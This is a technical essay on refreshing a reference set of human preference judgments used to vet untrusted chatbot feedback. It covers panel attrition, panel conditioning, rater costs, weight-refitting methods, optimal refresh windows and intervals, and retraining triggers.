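### How refreshment samples help

A refreshment sample is a group of newly recruited people who answer the same questions at the same time as the existing panel. Unlike the panel, it measures what the current population thinks without being affected by who was willing to stay for several waves.

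In the example, 75 of the 320 remaining members, or 23%, prefer the blunt reply. Suppose that a refreshment sample puts the figure at 30% and that the population has had no newcomers. Then about 150 of the 500 original members should now prefer the blunt reply, so the 180 who left must include about 75 of them, or 42% of those who left. The developer can give more weight to the remaining members who resemble the people who left, or correct the total directly. Without the refreshment sample, the developer would have to guess what those 180 people now think, because their last recorded answers are four years old.

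Replacing people who leave barely improves the precision of the measured change. With ρ at 0.6, the standard error is 2.5 points using only the 320 remaining members' answers, and it is still about 2.5 after adding 180 recruits to bring the second wave back to 500. The recruits are still useful because they represent newcomers and reveal the effect of attrition.

The correction also relies on assumptions. The refreshment sample can itself be unrepresentative, since some people refuse the first invitation and the panel has no earlier answers from them. A gap between recruits and existing members may also have causes other than attrition. One is that some recruits are new to the population, which a developer can correct for by comparing only people who joined the service at about the same time. Another is panel conditioning, in which having taken part before may change how existing members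 answer. Hillygus and Snell warn that this effect can be difficult to separate from attrition even with a refreshment sample.

### Does answering change the answers?

Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, separated panel conditioning from attrition in the GSS by comparing two groups in the 2008 round. The first group, 1,536 people, had already taken the survey in 2006, while the second, 1,581 people, were taking it for the first time. The returning group had already lost its least willing members, so to keep attrition from distorting the comparison, he included only first-timers who took part again in 2010. Everybody in both groups had therefore been willing to do at least two interviews, and the main remaining difference was experience with the survey. He also checked whether the two panels had lost different kinds of people and found no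 sign of it.

He tested 297 questions. If conditioning had no effect, about 15 would have shown a difference by chance at the usual 5% significance level, but 35 did. At the stricter 1% level, 21 did, compared with 3 expected. After a correction for the number of tests, which allows about one false finding in ten, 18 remained. These are some of them.

| Answer in 2008 | Had taken the survey before | First interview |
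|---|---|---|
| Government help for black Americans is about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The drop in refusals suggests that people trusted the survey more the second time, which improves the data. The differences in opinion are harder to interpret. The first is about 10 points, as large as the preference drift in the presenter example, and it appeared after a single interview two years earlier. Most questions showed no reliable effect, and the published version of the study, *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017), concludes only that panel conditioning affects at least some questions.

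Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* gives a more reassuring account. Pew, an American research organisation, runs an online panel of more than 13,000 people who take about two surveys a month. Its researchers chose six measures they thought conditioning was most likely to affect, covering news, political discussion, party identification, voter registration and voting. In November 2019 they asked all members about news and media. They then invited 10,855 people to six more surveys on that subject and left out the other 1,000, who were chosen at random. In August 2020 they questioned both groups again, along with new recruits.

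People who were surveyed more often reported less political engagement, although the researchers had worried that repeated questions would increase it. In this group, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the group surveyed less often. Recruits were more likely than the less frequently surveyed members to say they discussed politics nearly every day (24% compared with 18%). In a separate comparison of people who had joined in different years, newer members were 4 to 7 points less likely to say they were registered to vote. The researchers thought this suggested that joining the panel had prompted a few people to register. They found no lasting effect on turnout in official voting records, and none on party identification.

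Pew concluded that conditioning did not add significant error to its estimates. It thought fewer people reported following the news because they had become more honest, on the theory that people exaggerate good habits until they trust the researcher. This is plausible, but Pew had no independent record of how much news people followed, and it acknowledges that tiredness or rushing could also explain the fall. The random assignment does show that repeated questioning changed the answers by 7 points. This matters to a developer measuring drift whichever explanation is right, because answers can change between waves when preferences have not, for example if panel members become more candid.

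Neither study asked people to compare chatbot replies, and practice could change raters in other ways. After judging hundreds of pairs, they may notice factual errors that ordinary users miss, or settle on a shortcut such as choosing the shorter reply. These changes are hard to measure without new recruits for comparison. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which followed Austrian voters for up to 23 waves without independent fresh samples, instead examined whether signs of carelessness, such as failed attention checks or identical answers to every item in a grid, varied with the number of waves people had completed. But people who complete 23 waves are unusually willing to take surveys, so any difference between them and recent members might have existed from the start.

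A developer can build a better test into the panel by dividing the anchor's comparisons into two sets and randomly choosing which set each member judges in the first wave. In the second wave, everyone judges both sets, so half of the continuing members see each comparison for the second time and half see it for the first. Both halves have the same general experience of the panel and the same history of attrition, so a gap between their judgments measures the effect of having judged that comparison before. The developer would still need Halpern-Manners's method, with recruits who later come back, to measure the effect of being on the panel at all.

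Waiting longer between waves may also help. In a separate experiment with an internet panel, Halpern-Manners surveyed people again after a month or a year, and conditioning tended to be strongest when the surveys were close together. Limiting each member to a few waves, as the GSS did, reduces the number of highly practised raters, but it also reduces the overlap between waves.

The comparisons may also need replacing. Two replies from an old chatbot may come to look equally clumsy, and people's choice between them would then be weak evidence of what they want from a current one. But if the developer replaces the comparisons and the raters' answers change, it cannot tell whether preferences changed. Hillygus and Snell recommend a split ballot for this problem. For one wave, a random half of the panel would judge the old comparison and the other half its replacement. The difference between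 the halves measures the effect of the new material, and the developer can allow for it when comparing later answers with earlier ones. With 250 people in each half, that difference has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points on a single comparison, so it is better to replace only a few of the anchor's comparisons in each wave.

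## What a refresh costs and how to make it cheaper

Raters' pay is only part of the cost of renewing an anchor. The developer also has to recruit raters, check who they are, replace those who leave and have experts review disputed comparisons. It must then refit and retest every filter or reward model that relies on the anchor.

### Published prices

Prolific is a website where researchers and companies hire people for online studies. It requires them to pay participants at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, companies also pay a fee of 42.857% of participants' pay, so an hour of a rater's time at $12 costs $17.14. For universities and non-profits, the fee is one third of participants' pay.

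Everyone on Prolific chose to sign up. To build a probability panel, a survey organisation selects people at random and then tries to persuade them to join, which takes more work. NORC, an American survey organisation, draws households for its AmeriSpeak panel from a list covering over 97% of US households, and recruits them by post, by telephone and in person. RAND, a research institute with nationally representative panels, charges $20,750 for a ten-minute survey of 500 adults, or $41.50 per person. Ten minutes of one person's time on Prolific costs a company $2.86 at the recommended rate.

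Experts' pay varies more widely. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports paying 46 contractors $35 an hour and using three of them for every comparison. Each contractor had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to evaluate AI systems, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour, as Angelo reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026). Mercor's advertisements offered from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for experts in finance.

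| Raters | Published rate | Cost of ten minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants, hired by a company | $12 an hour plus fee | $2.86 |
| Graders in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | $35 an hour | $5.83 |
| Mercor's experts, on average | $86 an hour | $14.33 |
| RAND panel, 2,000 adults | $62,000 for ten minutes | $31.00 |
| RAND panel, 500 adults | $20,750 for ten minutes | $41.50 |

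The two expert rates cover only the experts' pay, while a survey organisation's price also covers preparing the data. The package in RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing*, for example, includes survey weights and technical documentation.

A developer can buy a few questions more cheaply in an omnibus survey, which several clients share. NORC charges $1,000 to ask 1,000 adults a question, and $750 per question from the eleventh onward. RAND charges $2,000 to ask 2,000 adults a question, but runs this survey only in April and October and accepts at most eight questions from each client. Both charge about a dollar or less per answer. However, NORC's price is for a simple closed question, and RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* says that more complex questions are priced separately, so a comparison of two long replies would probably cost more. These surveys also sample all adults rather than a chatbot's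 users. An omnibus survey is therefore better suited to checking a few short comparisons than to replacing the whole anchor.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants 500 usable raters for the second wave of a panel. Of the original 500 members, 350 return, and the developer must replace the other 150. Each rater spends 50 minutes judging 50 comparisons and 10 minutes on identity and attention checks. The pay rates come from the published prices above, and all other numbers are assumptions.

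| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater pay and platform fee | 500 hours at $17.14 | $8,571 |
| Recruiting replacements | Two-minute screening of 519 people, plus an hour for each of 23 recruits who fail the checks | $691 |
| Keeping existing members | $10 bonus for each of 350 people, plus fee | $5,000 |
| Verification | Supervising 100 raters by video for an hour each, at $35 an hour | $3,500 |
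| Expert review | Three experts spend 15 minutes on each of 20 disputed comparisons, at $86 an hour | $1,290 |
| Refitting and retesting | 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **$27,052** |

The screening figure assumes that one person in three uses the chatbot. The number of recruits who fail attention checks is based on the kidney study described earlier, in which 1,227 of 1,410 participants passed every check.

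The total is about $54 per usable rater, more than three times the $17.14 for an hour of rating. Doubling the panel to 1,000 would raise the total by only about half, to $41,314, if the developer still supervised 100 raters. The standard error on an evenly split comparison would fall from 2.2 to 1.6 percentage points. A probability panel would cost far more. RAND's list price for five extra minutes with 500 adults is $9,375. If that rate continued up to an hour, the interviews alone would cost about $114,500, compared with $8,571 in the table.

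Expert review is cheap here because experts can settle only some disputes. They can identify bad medical advice in a reply, but they cannot say whether users prefer a warm tone. Even on factual questions, one expert may not be enough. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical experts and fact-checkers looked for errors in sections of chatbots' answers to health questions. Two medical experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time about whether it contained an error, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

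The refitting line is the least certain, because it excludes computing and there is no published price for the work. It could be small for a simple screening rule and enormous for a developer that retrains a large chatbot. Some retesting costs almost nothing, though. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a separate team could exclude graders who failed attention checks or had low agreement with others, and it excluded one. When the researchers restored that grader's 14 reviews, their main result moved from 72.4% to 72.3%. A developer can do the same with every rater it rejects. If restoring their answers noticeably changes the anchor, the developer should find out whether the checks removed careless people or people with different preferences.

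### What a completed series costs

A completed series of interviews with the same person costs more than the price of one interview suggests, because some people drop out before finishing. In the kidney study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, only 404 of 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 did so in all five.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions completed 1,662 between them. If each of the other 1,006 participants completed at least one, the study paid for at least 2,668 sessions, which is at least 6.6 for every person who completed three or more and 20.2 for every person who completed all five.

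The researchers paid $12 an hour. At that rate, a half-hour session would cost a platform $8.57, including Prolific's company fee.

| Series | Cost if nobody dropped out | Minimum cost with the study's retention |
|---|---|---|
| Three sessions | $26 | $57 |
| Five sessions | $43 | $173 |

These figures divide the cost of the whole study by the number of people who completed each series. That makes sense for a developer who needs three waves to separate lasting change from noise. For an anchor that only needs to describe current preferences, answers from people who didn't complete a series are useful too. A developer could therefore save money by spending heavily to retain only part of the panel and accepting more turnover in the rest. It should choose that part at random rather than by who is easiest to keep.

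A refresh can take considerable effort. Wagner and colleagues report that interviewers for the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, made an average of two or three calls per member in each wave in the 1960s and 1970s. By the late 2010s and early 2020s, the average was between 17 and 21.

Shorter sessions might reduce these costs as well as raters' pay. In one study that Wagner and colleagues describe, 72% of people who found the first interview not at all burdensome took part in the second, compared with 52% of those who found it somewhat or very burdensome. This correlation may not be causal, since people who dislike surveys may call any interview a burden. Better-targeted payments could also help. A recent experiment found that larger incentives raised participation only among people who had missed the previous wave. If that holds for chatbot raters, much of the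 $5,000 in bonuses would go to people who would have returned anyway.

### Fitting new weights to fixed dimensions

Rachel Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheaper way to update a system when people's values change. The developer collects a large set of comparisons once and learns a few dimensions that explain how people's preferences differ. Each reply gets a score on every dimension, and each rater gets a weight for every dimension. A rater's reward for reply i is

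R(i) = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + w_Kφ_K(i)

where φ₁(i) to φ_K(i) are the reply's scores on the K dimensions and w₁ to w_K are the rater's weights. For a later update, the developer asks new raters a small selection of the original questions. It keeps the method of scoring replies unchanged and calculates only the new raters' weights.

The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry formula. For each new rater, the developer finds the weights that minimise

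Σ −log P(chosen reply preferred) + λ(w₁² + … + w_K²)

The sum covers the rater's comparisons. The last term, with λ set to 0.5 in the experiment, discourages very large weights. Without it, the weights could grow without limit if one set of weights explained all of the rater's few answers perfectly.

Freedman uses the fitted raters as a jury. The chatbot produces several candidate replies, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding new raters to the jury pool can change the system's choices without retraining the chatbot. Freedman also bounds how far the preferences of a jury of recent raters can lag behind the population's.

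In a proof of concept, Freedman used six dimensions from a questionnaire on moral attitudes and simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each century had two groups, whose average weights she set by hand. Two of them show how the method represents a change of values.

| Average weight | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
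| 16th-century traditionalists | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 21st-century progressives | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

One answer in the experiment supports equal rights for women. It scores 1 on care, 2 on equality, −1 on authority and 0 on the rest. Its reward is −2.7 with the traditionalists' weights (0.5 − 2.0 − 1.2) and 4.0 with the progressives' weights. An answer that defends the husband's rule over the household gets rewards of 6.4 and −3.6, respectively. The ranking reverses because the weights differ, while each answer's scores stay the same.

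Each simulated rater made 20 comparisons between answers to six questions, on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce. The choices included random variation. Freedman then tested the fitted weights on answers to three other questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft trials. The fitted weights put 91% of pairs in the same order as the true weights for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

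Twenty noisy choices can be enough to estimate six weights if the six dimensions are the right ones. The experiment could not show what happens when they are wrong, because Freedman used the same dimensions to create the raters and to estimate their weights. A real developer would have to learn the dimensions from data. The experiment also used a language model to write all the answers and two fresh copies of it to score them. Freedman acknowledges that when jurors came from a single century, the hand-set weights largely determined which answers won.

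Some uses of an anchor also need more than high ranking agreement. Multiplying all of a rater's weights by the same number changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking. If the penalty on large weights makes them too small, the predicted probabilities will be too close to even. This doesn't affect a jury, which uses only rankings, but it would affect a filter that compares votes with an expected share of 30%. Freedman did not test the method as a filter for untrusted feedback.

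### Values outside the dimensions

The most serious limit is that new weights cannot represent a value that the fixed dimensions leave out. Suppose a developer learned two dimensions, warmth and length, and users later start to object to flattery. If two replies are equally warm and long but only one is flattering, the model gives them equal rewards whatever the weights are. It will predict that users split evenly between the replies even if 90% of them reject the flattering one, and adding raters will not help.

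The model can also go wrong in a less obvious way if most of the flattering replies in the re-asked comparisons are warm, because fitting it to users' dislike of flattery will also lower the weight on warmth. The updated system would favour colder replies in general, including for the panicking presenter, who might still want sympathy without flattery.

A developer can look for this problem by holding back some comparisons and checking the model's predictions on them. If the model predicts that 50% of 500 raters will prefer a reply and 60% do, the gap is more than four standard errors. Several such errors on replies that share a feature would suggest a missing dimension. The developer would then have to relearn the dimensions, at a cost closer to the original.

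Having only a few weights to update saves less in the worked budget than one might expect. Cutting each rater's work from 50 comparisons to 20 would shorten a session from an hour to half an hour and save about $6,200 on pay, supervision and failed recruits, or 23% of the total. Even if refitting and retesting were also free, the total would fall by only a little over half, because the developer would still have to find, verify and keep the same people. The saving would be much larger for a developer that would otherwise repeat its original data collection or retrain a large model. Freedman describes updating the weights as orders of magnitude cheaper than retraining, but the experiment did not measure the cost of either.

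### Re-asking only some comparisons

A developer can save the same $6,200 without any new model by re-asking 20 of the anchor's 50 comparisons and keeping the old answers to the other 30. This partial re-verification works well if preferences have changed only on those 20. Freedman's updating step also involves choosing which questions to ask. For the proof of concept, she used a language model and manual filtering to select questions on subjects where she expected values to differ between centuries, such as gender roles, marriage and religion. She leaves a better selection method to future work.

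Disagreement can instead guide which comparisons to re-ask. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a system for improving the written definitions that language models use to label text. Experts label examples on which several models disagree, and the system uses their answers to revise the definitions. It leaves the definitions of labels that do not appear in those answers unchanged. Similarly, a developer could re-ask the comparisons on which new, unfiltered feedback differs most from the anchor.

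But an old answer may no longer be right even when annotators don't disagree about it. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections for expert review, 402 of them because human annotators disagreed. Another 389 were included only because a language model had flagged a possible error. The model had found no error in 173 of the sections that medical experts judged to contain one. A further 35 sections were included because the researchers had altered the questions in a way that should have produced an error, but neither the annotators nor the model had marked one. A developer cannot plant unexpected changes of preference in the same way, so it needs to re-ask some comparisons at random.

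Suppose the developer expects change on ten of the 50 comparisons, but preferences have also changed on four of the other 40. If it re-asks the ten and another ten chosen at random from the 40, it has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. With only five random choices, the chance is 43%. If it instead chooses all 20 by guessing where preferences have changed, it could miss all four.

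Random choices also help keep the developer from overestimating drift. If preferences have moved by ten percentage points on the ten expected comparisons and by one point on the other 40, the average movement is 2.8 points. A developer who measured only the expected comparisons would estimate ten points. Setting the age-dependent tolerance for the whole anchor from that estimate would give attackers much more room than honest drift requires. The developer should estimate drift separately for the expected comparisons and the random ones, then weight each estimate by the number of comparisons its group represents.

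## How often to refresh the reference set

A developer can renew an anchor a little every month, replace it on a fixed schedule, or replace it when there are signs that preferences have changed. An anchor goes out of date if it is refreshed too rarely, but refreshing it too often wastes money. The formulas below for the best window and the best interval are illustrative derivations, and the examples use assumed drift rates and dollar amounts.

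### A rolling window

Freedman, who proposed fitting new raters' weights to fixed dimensions, also describes a jury that changes gradually. Each period, the developer recruits N new raters from the current population and drops those who joined ω or more periods ago, so the jury always has ωN members. Freedman proves that

tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

Tracking error is how far people's positions would have to move, on average, for the jury's preferences to match those of the current population. The drift rate δ uses the same scale.

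Estimation error is the average gap between the jurors' real weights and the weights the developer calculates for them. Asking each juror more questions would normally reduce it, but a longer window has no consistent effect. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors never represent a population exactly, and it shrinks as the window gets longer. The last term is staleness. The newest jurors joined this period and the oldest joined ω − 1 periods ago, so on average they joined (ω − 1)/2 periods ago. The population can have moved by at most δ in each period.

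The bound holds whether individuals change their minds or newcomers replace them, because each period's recruits come from the population at that time. However, it does not cover values outside the fixed dimensions.

Freedman notes that a developer could solve for the best window but gives no formula. The calculation is simple for one comparison between two replies. The distance between two groups is then the difference between the shares that prefer the blunt reply, and the typical sampling error is σ/√(ωN), where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. Leaving out estimation error, and writing ω in place of ω − 1 because this does not affect the answer, the developer minimises

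σ/√(ωN) + ωδ/2

Lengthening the window by a month lowers sampling error by about σ/(2√N · ω^(3/2)) and raises staleness by δ/2. The best window is the one at which these are equal:

ω* = (σ / (δ√N))^(2/3)

If σ is 0.5, N is 100 new raters a month and the drift δ is 0.005 (half a percentage point) a month, then σ/(δ√N) is 10 and ω* is 4.6, or about five months.

| Window | Raters in it | Sampling error | Staleness, at most | Total |
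|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 5.0 points | 0 | 5.0 points |
| 3 months | 300 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 months | 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 800 | 1.8 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 1.4 | 2.75 | 4.2 |
| 24 months | 2,400 | 1.0 | 5.75 | 6.8 |

Any window between three and eight months does nearly as well as the best one, so the developer does not need to know δ precisely. A two-year window more than doubles the error, although it contains almost five times as many raters as the five-month window.

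The answer does not apply to a jury that has to reproduce the full distribution of a population's values. With six dimensions, the upper bound Freedman cites for sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to the fifth root of the number of jurors. Halving that bound would take about 32 times as many people, compared with four times as many when estimating a single share.

The same trade-off appears in the general theory of learning from drifting data. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the standard approach, which chooses the number of recent samples that balances sampling error against drift. The resulting error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, as it does with ω*. This approach requires a known limit on the drift, which they call unrealistic, so they offer a method that does not need one. It starts with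 the newest sample and doubles the window until the estimates from the current and doubled windows differ by too much, then keeps the shorter window. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the best error bound that any window could give. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar procedure for categorical data, which would suit votes with more than two possible answers.

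Not knowing the drift rate still leads to a larger error. Suppose the developer in the example uses a simplified version of the doubling method, and stops when the newer and older halves of the doubled window differ by more than two standard errors. Going from 8 months to 16, the halves should differ by about 4 points, but two standard errors are 5 points, so the developer will usually accept the longer window. Going from 16 to 32, the expected difference is 8 points and two standard errors are 3.5, so the developer will almost always stop and keep the 16-month window. Its total error is up to 5.0 points, compared with 3.2 for the best window.

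### A fixed interval

A rolling window requires updating the anchor, and everything that depends on it, every month. If each update requires expensive retesting, replacing the whole anchor every τ months may be cheaper. Let K be the cost of one refresh, including raters' pay and refitting, and let L be the monthly loss per squared percentage point of error in the anchor. A two-point error therefore causes four times the loss of a one-point error.

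If preferences drift steadily by δ points a month, an anchor that is a months old is wrong by δa points. The average of (δa)² over an interval of τ months is δ²τ²/3, so the total monthly cost is

K/τ + Lδ²τ²/3

This is lowest when K/τ² equals 2Lδ²τ/3, which gives

τ* = (3K / (2Lδ²))^(1/3)

Preferences might instead wander, moving up in some months and down in others. In a random walk with a variance of s² a month, the expected squared error after a months is s²a, its average over the interval is s²τ/2, and the best interval is

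τ* = √(2K / (Ls²))

If K is $20,000, L is $2,000 and δ is half a point, the best interval under steady drift is 3.9 months. With the same K and L, and s² at 0.25 so that a typical monthly movement is also half a point, the best interval under a random walk is 8.9 months. The second interval is longer because movements in a random walk partly cancel. After nine months, steady drift has moved preferences by 4.5 points, while a random walk has typically moved them by 1.5.

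| Interval | Monthly cost, steady drift | Monthly cost, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20,167 | $20,250 |
| 4 months | $7,667 | $6,000 |
| 9 months | $15,722 | $4,472 |
| 12 months | $25,667 | $4,667 |
| 24 months | $96,833 | $6,833 |

A developer who cannot tell which kind of drift to expect should choose an interval closer to four months. If preferences wander, this costs about $1,500 a month more than the best schedule, whereas choosing nine months when the drift is steady costs about $8,000 a month more.

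These costs leave out sampling error because it does not depend on the interval, but it can cost more than staleness. With 500 raters, the standard error on an evenly split comparison is 2.2 points. The squared error of 5 adds $10,000 a month, about four times the cost of staleness on the best steady-drift schedule. This developer should therefore run larger refreshes slightly less often. Doubling the panel would halve the loss from sampling error and add about $14,000 to K, using the rates in the earlier worked budget. The best interval would lengthen to 4.7 months, and the total cost would fall from about $17,700 a month to $16,000.

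Of the three inputs, K is the easiest to know, because the developer will have the invoices after one refresh. L is probably the hardest, because estimating it means putting a price on replies that suit users slightly less well and on honest raters whom the filter rejects, and neither appears in any accounts. The squared form may also be wrong. Under the screening rule described earlier, rejections rose steeply once honest raters' match rate fell below the cutoff, so a small further error could increase the loss sharply. But when drift is steady, the interval varies with the cube root of K/L, so an estimate of L that is eight times too high only halves the interval.

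An error in δ matters more. If the true drift is twice the assumed rate, the interval should be 37% shorter. δ is also slow to measure. At half a point a month, preferences move by only two points between refreshes four months apart, while the standard error of the change on one comparison is 2 to 3 points. To estimate δ, the developer would have to combine many comparisons or wait for several refreshes. A series of refreshes would also help identify the kind of drift, since steady drift tends to continue in the same direction.

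### What a trigger could save

A fixed schedule triggers a refresh even if nothing has changed, and delays one even if preferences have just shifted sharply. In principle, it is better to refresh in response to change. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation* (2017) compares the two approaches for a quantity that follows a continuous random walk. When measurements arrive without delay, equal spacing is best if the person scheduling them cannot observe the quantity in between. If they can, it is best to measure each time the quantity has moved a set distance from its last measured value. At the same average rate, this cuts the mean squared error to a third of what equal spacing gives.

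In the example, a developer who always knew the true share could refresh whenever it had moved by two points, which would happen about every 15 months. The total cost would fall from $4,472 a month to about $2,600, but this excludes the cost of tracking the true share. A survey of 500 people has a standard error larger than the two-point movement the developer is looking for.

Practical triggers therefore rely on estimates. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining a model when

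probability of a shift > churn cost / bias cost

Churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed, including computing, staff time and the risk that the new model is worse. Bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model until somebody replaces it. If retraining costs the same whether or not there has been a shift, the rule compares that certain cost with the expected bias cost. In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the developer expects the model to stay stale for more than two days.

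For the anchor, suppose the next scheduled refresh is six months away and the developer suspects a three-point shift. If the suspicion is right, waiting would cost $108,000 (9 × $2,000 × 6), so an immediate refresh at $20,000 is worthwhile if the probability of the shift is above 19%. If the suspected shift is only one point, waiting would cost $12,000, so the developer should wait even if the shift is certain.

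Katz recommends raising the estimated probability around known events, such as product launches, and checking whether the decision changes when the cost estimates are doubled or halved. The article offers a way of reasoning but reports no experiments. It also assumes the developer has some signal of change that costs less than retraining.

### Experiments with retraining rules

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, study a developer who can retrain a model at any of T dates. The aim is to minimise

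α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates at all T dates

Here α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Each error rate depends on when the developer last trained the model and when the model is in use.

They prove a limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain. If moving the training date by one period never changes the error rate by more than g, the limit is T − √(α/g), where T is the number of decisions and α is the cost of one retraining. With 12 monthly decisions, g = 0.01 and α = 1, the best schedule has at most two retrainings. The limit can be loose. In this example, even retraining every month would reduce the summed error rates by at most 0.78, which is less than the cost of one retraining, so the best schedule has none.

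Their method, called UPF, uses a simple regression to forecast the error rates of current and future models from those of past ones. At each date, it makes a pessimistic estimate (the 95th percentile) of the total cost with and without retraining, and chooses the option with the lower estimate. Regol and colleagues tested it on five real datasets and two synthetic ones. These are the results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. CARA is an earlier method that weighs retraining costs, ADWIN is a statistical test that signals a change in the data, and the last row shows the results with perfect knowledge of the future.

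| Method | Retrainings when they are expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrainings when they are cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN (5% significance level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed schedule chosen by CARA | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN does not factor in cost, so it triggered the same number of retrainings in both cases. UPF adapted, but when the retraining cost was low it still retrained less than half as often as it should have. Across a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on flight delays. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 for UPF and 0.1294 for CARA on a dataset of Yelp reviews.

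*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) gives stronger evidence for retraining on a fixed schedule. Across 3,933 runs, it compares fixed intervals with two triggers, a threshold on the recent error rate and the ADWIN drift detector. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the synthetic data, the correct labels changed halfway through, either abruptly, gradually or back and forth. The table shows accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

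| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold trigger reacted to noise. It used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change happened and sometimes had none left afterwards. ADWIN triggered too rarely, especially when the change was gradual, because gradual change rarely produced the sharp contrast between older and newer errors that it tests for. The triggers did better when labels kept switching back and forth, but their lead could have been due to chance.

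Delays also caused some scheduled retrainings to be skipped. A new retraining could not start while another was in progress, so when each took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, about half never happened. Recruiting and verifying raters can take weeks, so a developer with a very short refresh interval could have the same problem.

The two studies partly disagree. In the tests by Regol and colleagues, ADWIN at the 5% level had a lower total cost than the fixed schedule on six of seven datasets. One likely reason is that these tests did not cap the number of retrainings, so a false alarm added to the total cost but did not prevent a later retraining. Dasari used only a linear model and assumed that correct labels arrived immediately.

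That assumption is the main obstacle to using either result for anchors. Both studies supply fresh, correctly labelled data at every step and treat retraining as the expense. With an anchor, the verified answers are also a large part of the expense. Dasari's other main result is more encouraging for a rolling window. When the model also learned a little from every new labelled example, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Regularly adding a few verified answers might similarly make large refreshes less urgent, although nobody has tested this with preferences.

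### Why a trigger may never fire

Untrusted feedback is the cheapest signal that preferences have changed, but the anchor filters much of it before the developer sees it. As in the earlier example, even after half of all honest raters have changed their preferences, the raters who pass the filter can match the anchor as well as before, so a refresh trigger based on a fall in their agreement would not fire.

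Katz's rule would fail too. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability of a three-point shift, just above the 19% needed to justify a refresh. About 470 accepted raters then show no fall in agreement. If the developer treats them as representative, the estimated probability of a shift drops almost to zero. Collecting more filtered feedback would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

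*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this kind of error can be as large as the model allows. The paper considers decisions such as lending, where a lender learns whether people repay only if it accepts them. In lending terms, the proof uses two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The smaller group makes up 10% of applicants. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. At 0 it treats the groups alike, and higher values favour the smaller group. With data on everyone, the best value is 0. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the smaller group, sees all of its members repay, and retrains the model to B, even though the applicants never changed.

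Their remedy is to assume the worst about the missing outcomes, within limits set by what the lender already knows. The final error is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people and when the limits are tighter. For preferences, the limits may be too wide to help. If a developer rejects 53% of raters and 30% of the rest prefer the blunt reply, the share of all raters who prefer it could be from 14% to 67%.

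Monitoring users' prompts instead of their votes would avoid the filter but miss the most important kind of change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that, without labels, a detector can find only changes that affect the inputs. For example, it would miss the change if users started wanting blunter answers but kept sending the same prompts.

### A small sample outside the filter

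Companies that block suspicious payments have a similar problem. According to the abstract of a PyData talk about the payments company Stripe, if the company trained only on payments it had not blocked, new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier ones had stopped. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes how Stripe added some randomness to its decisions so that it could evaluate its current model correctly and train the next one on unbiased data.

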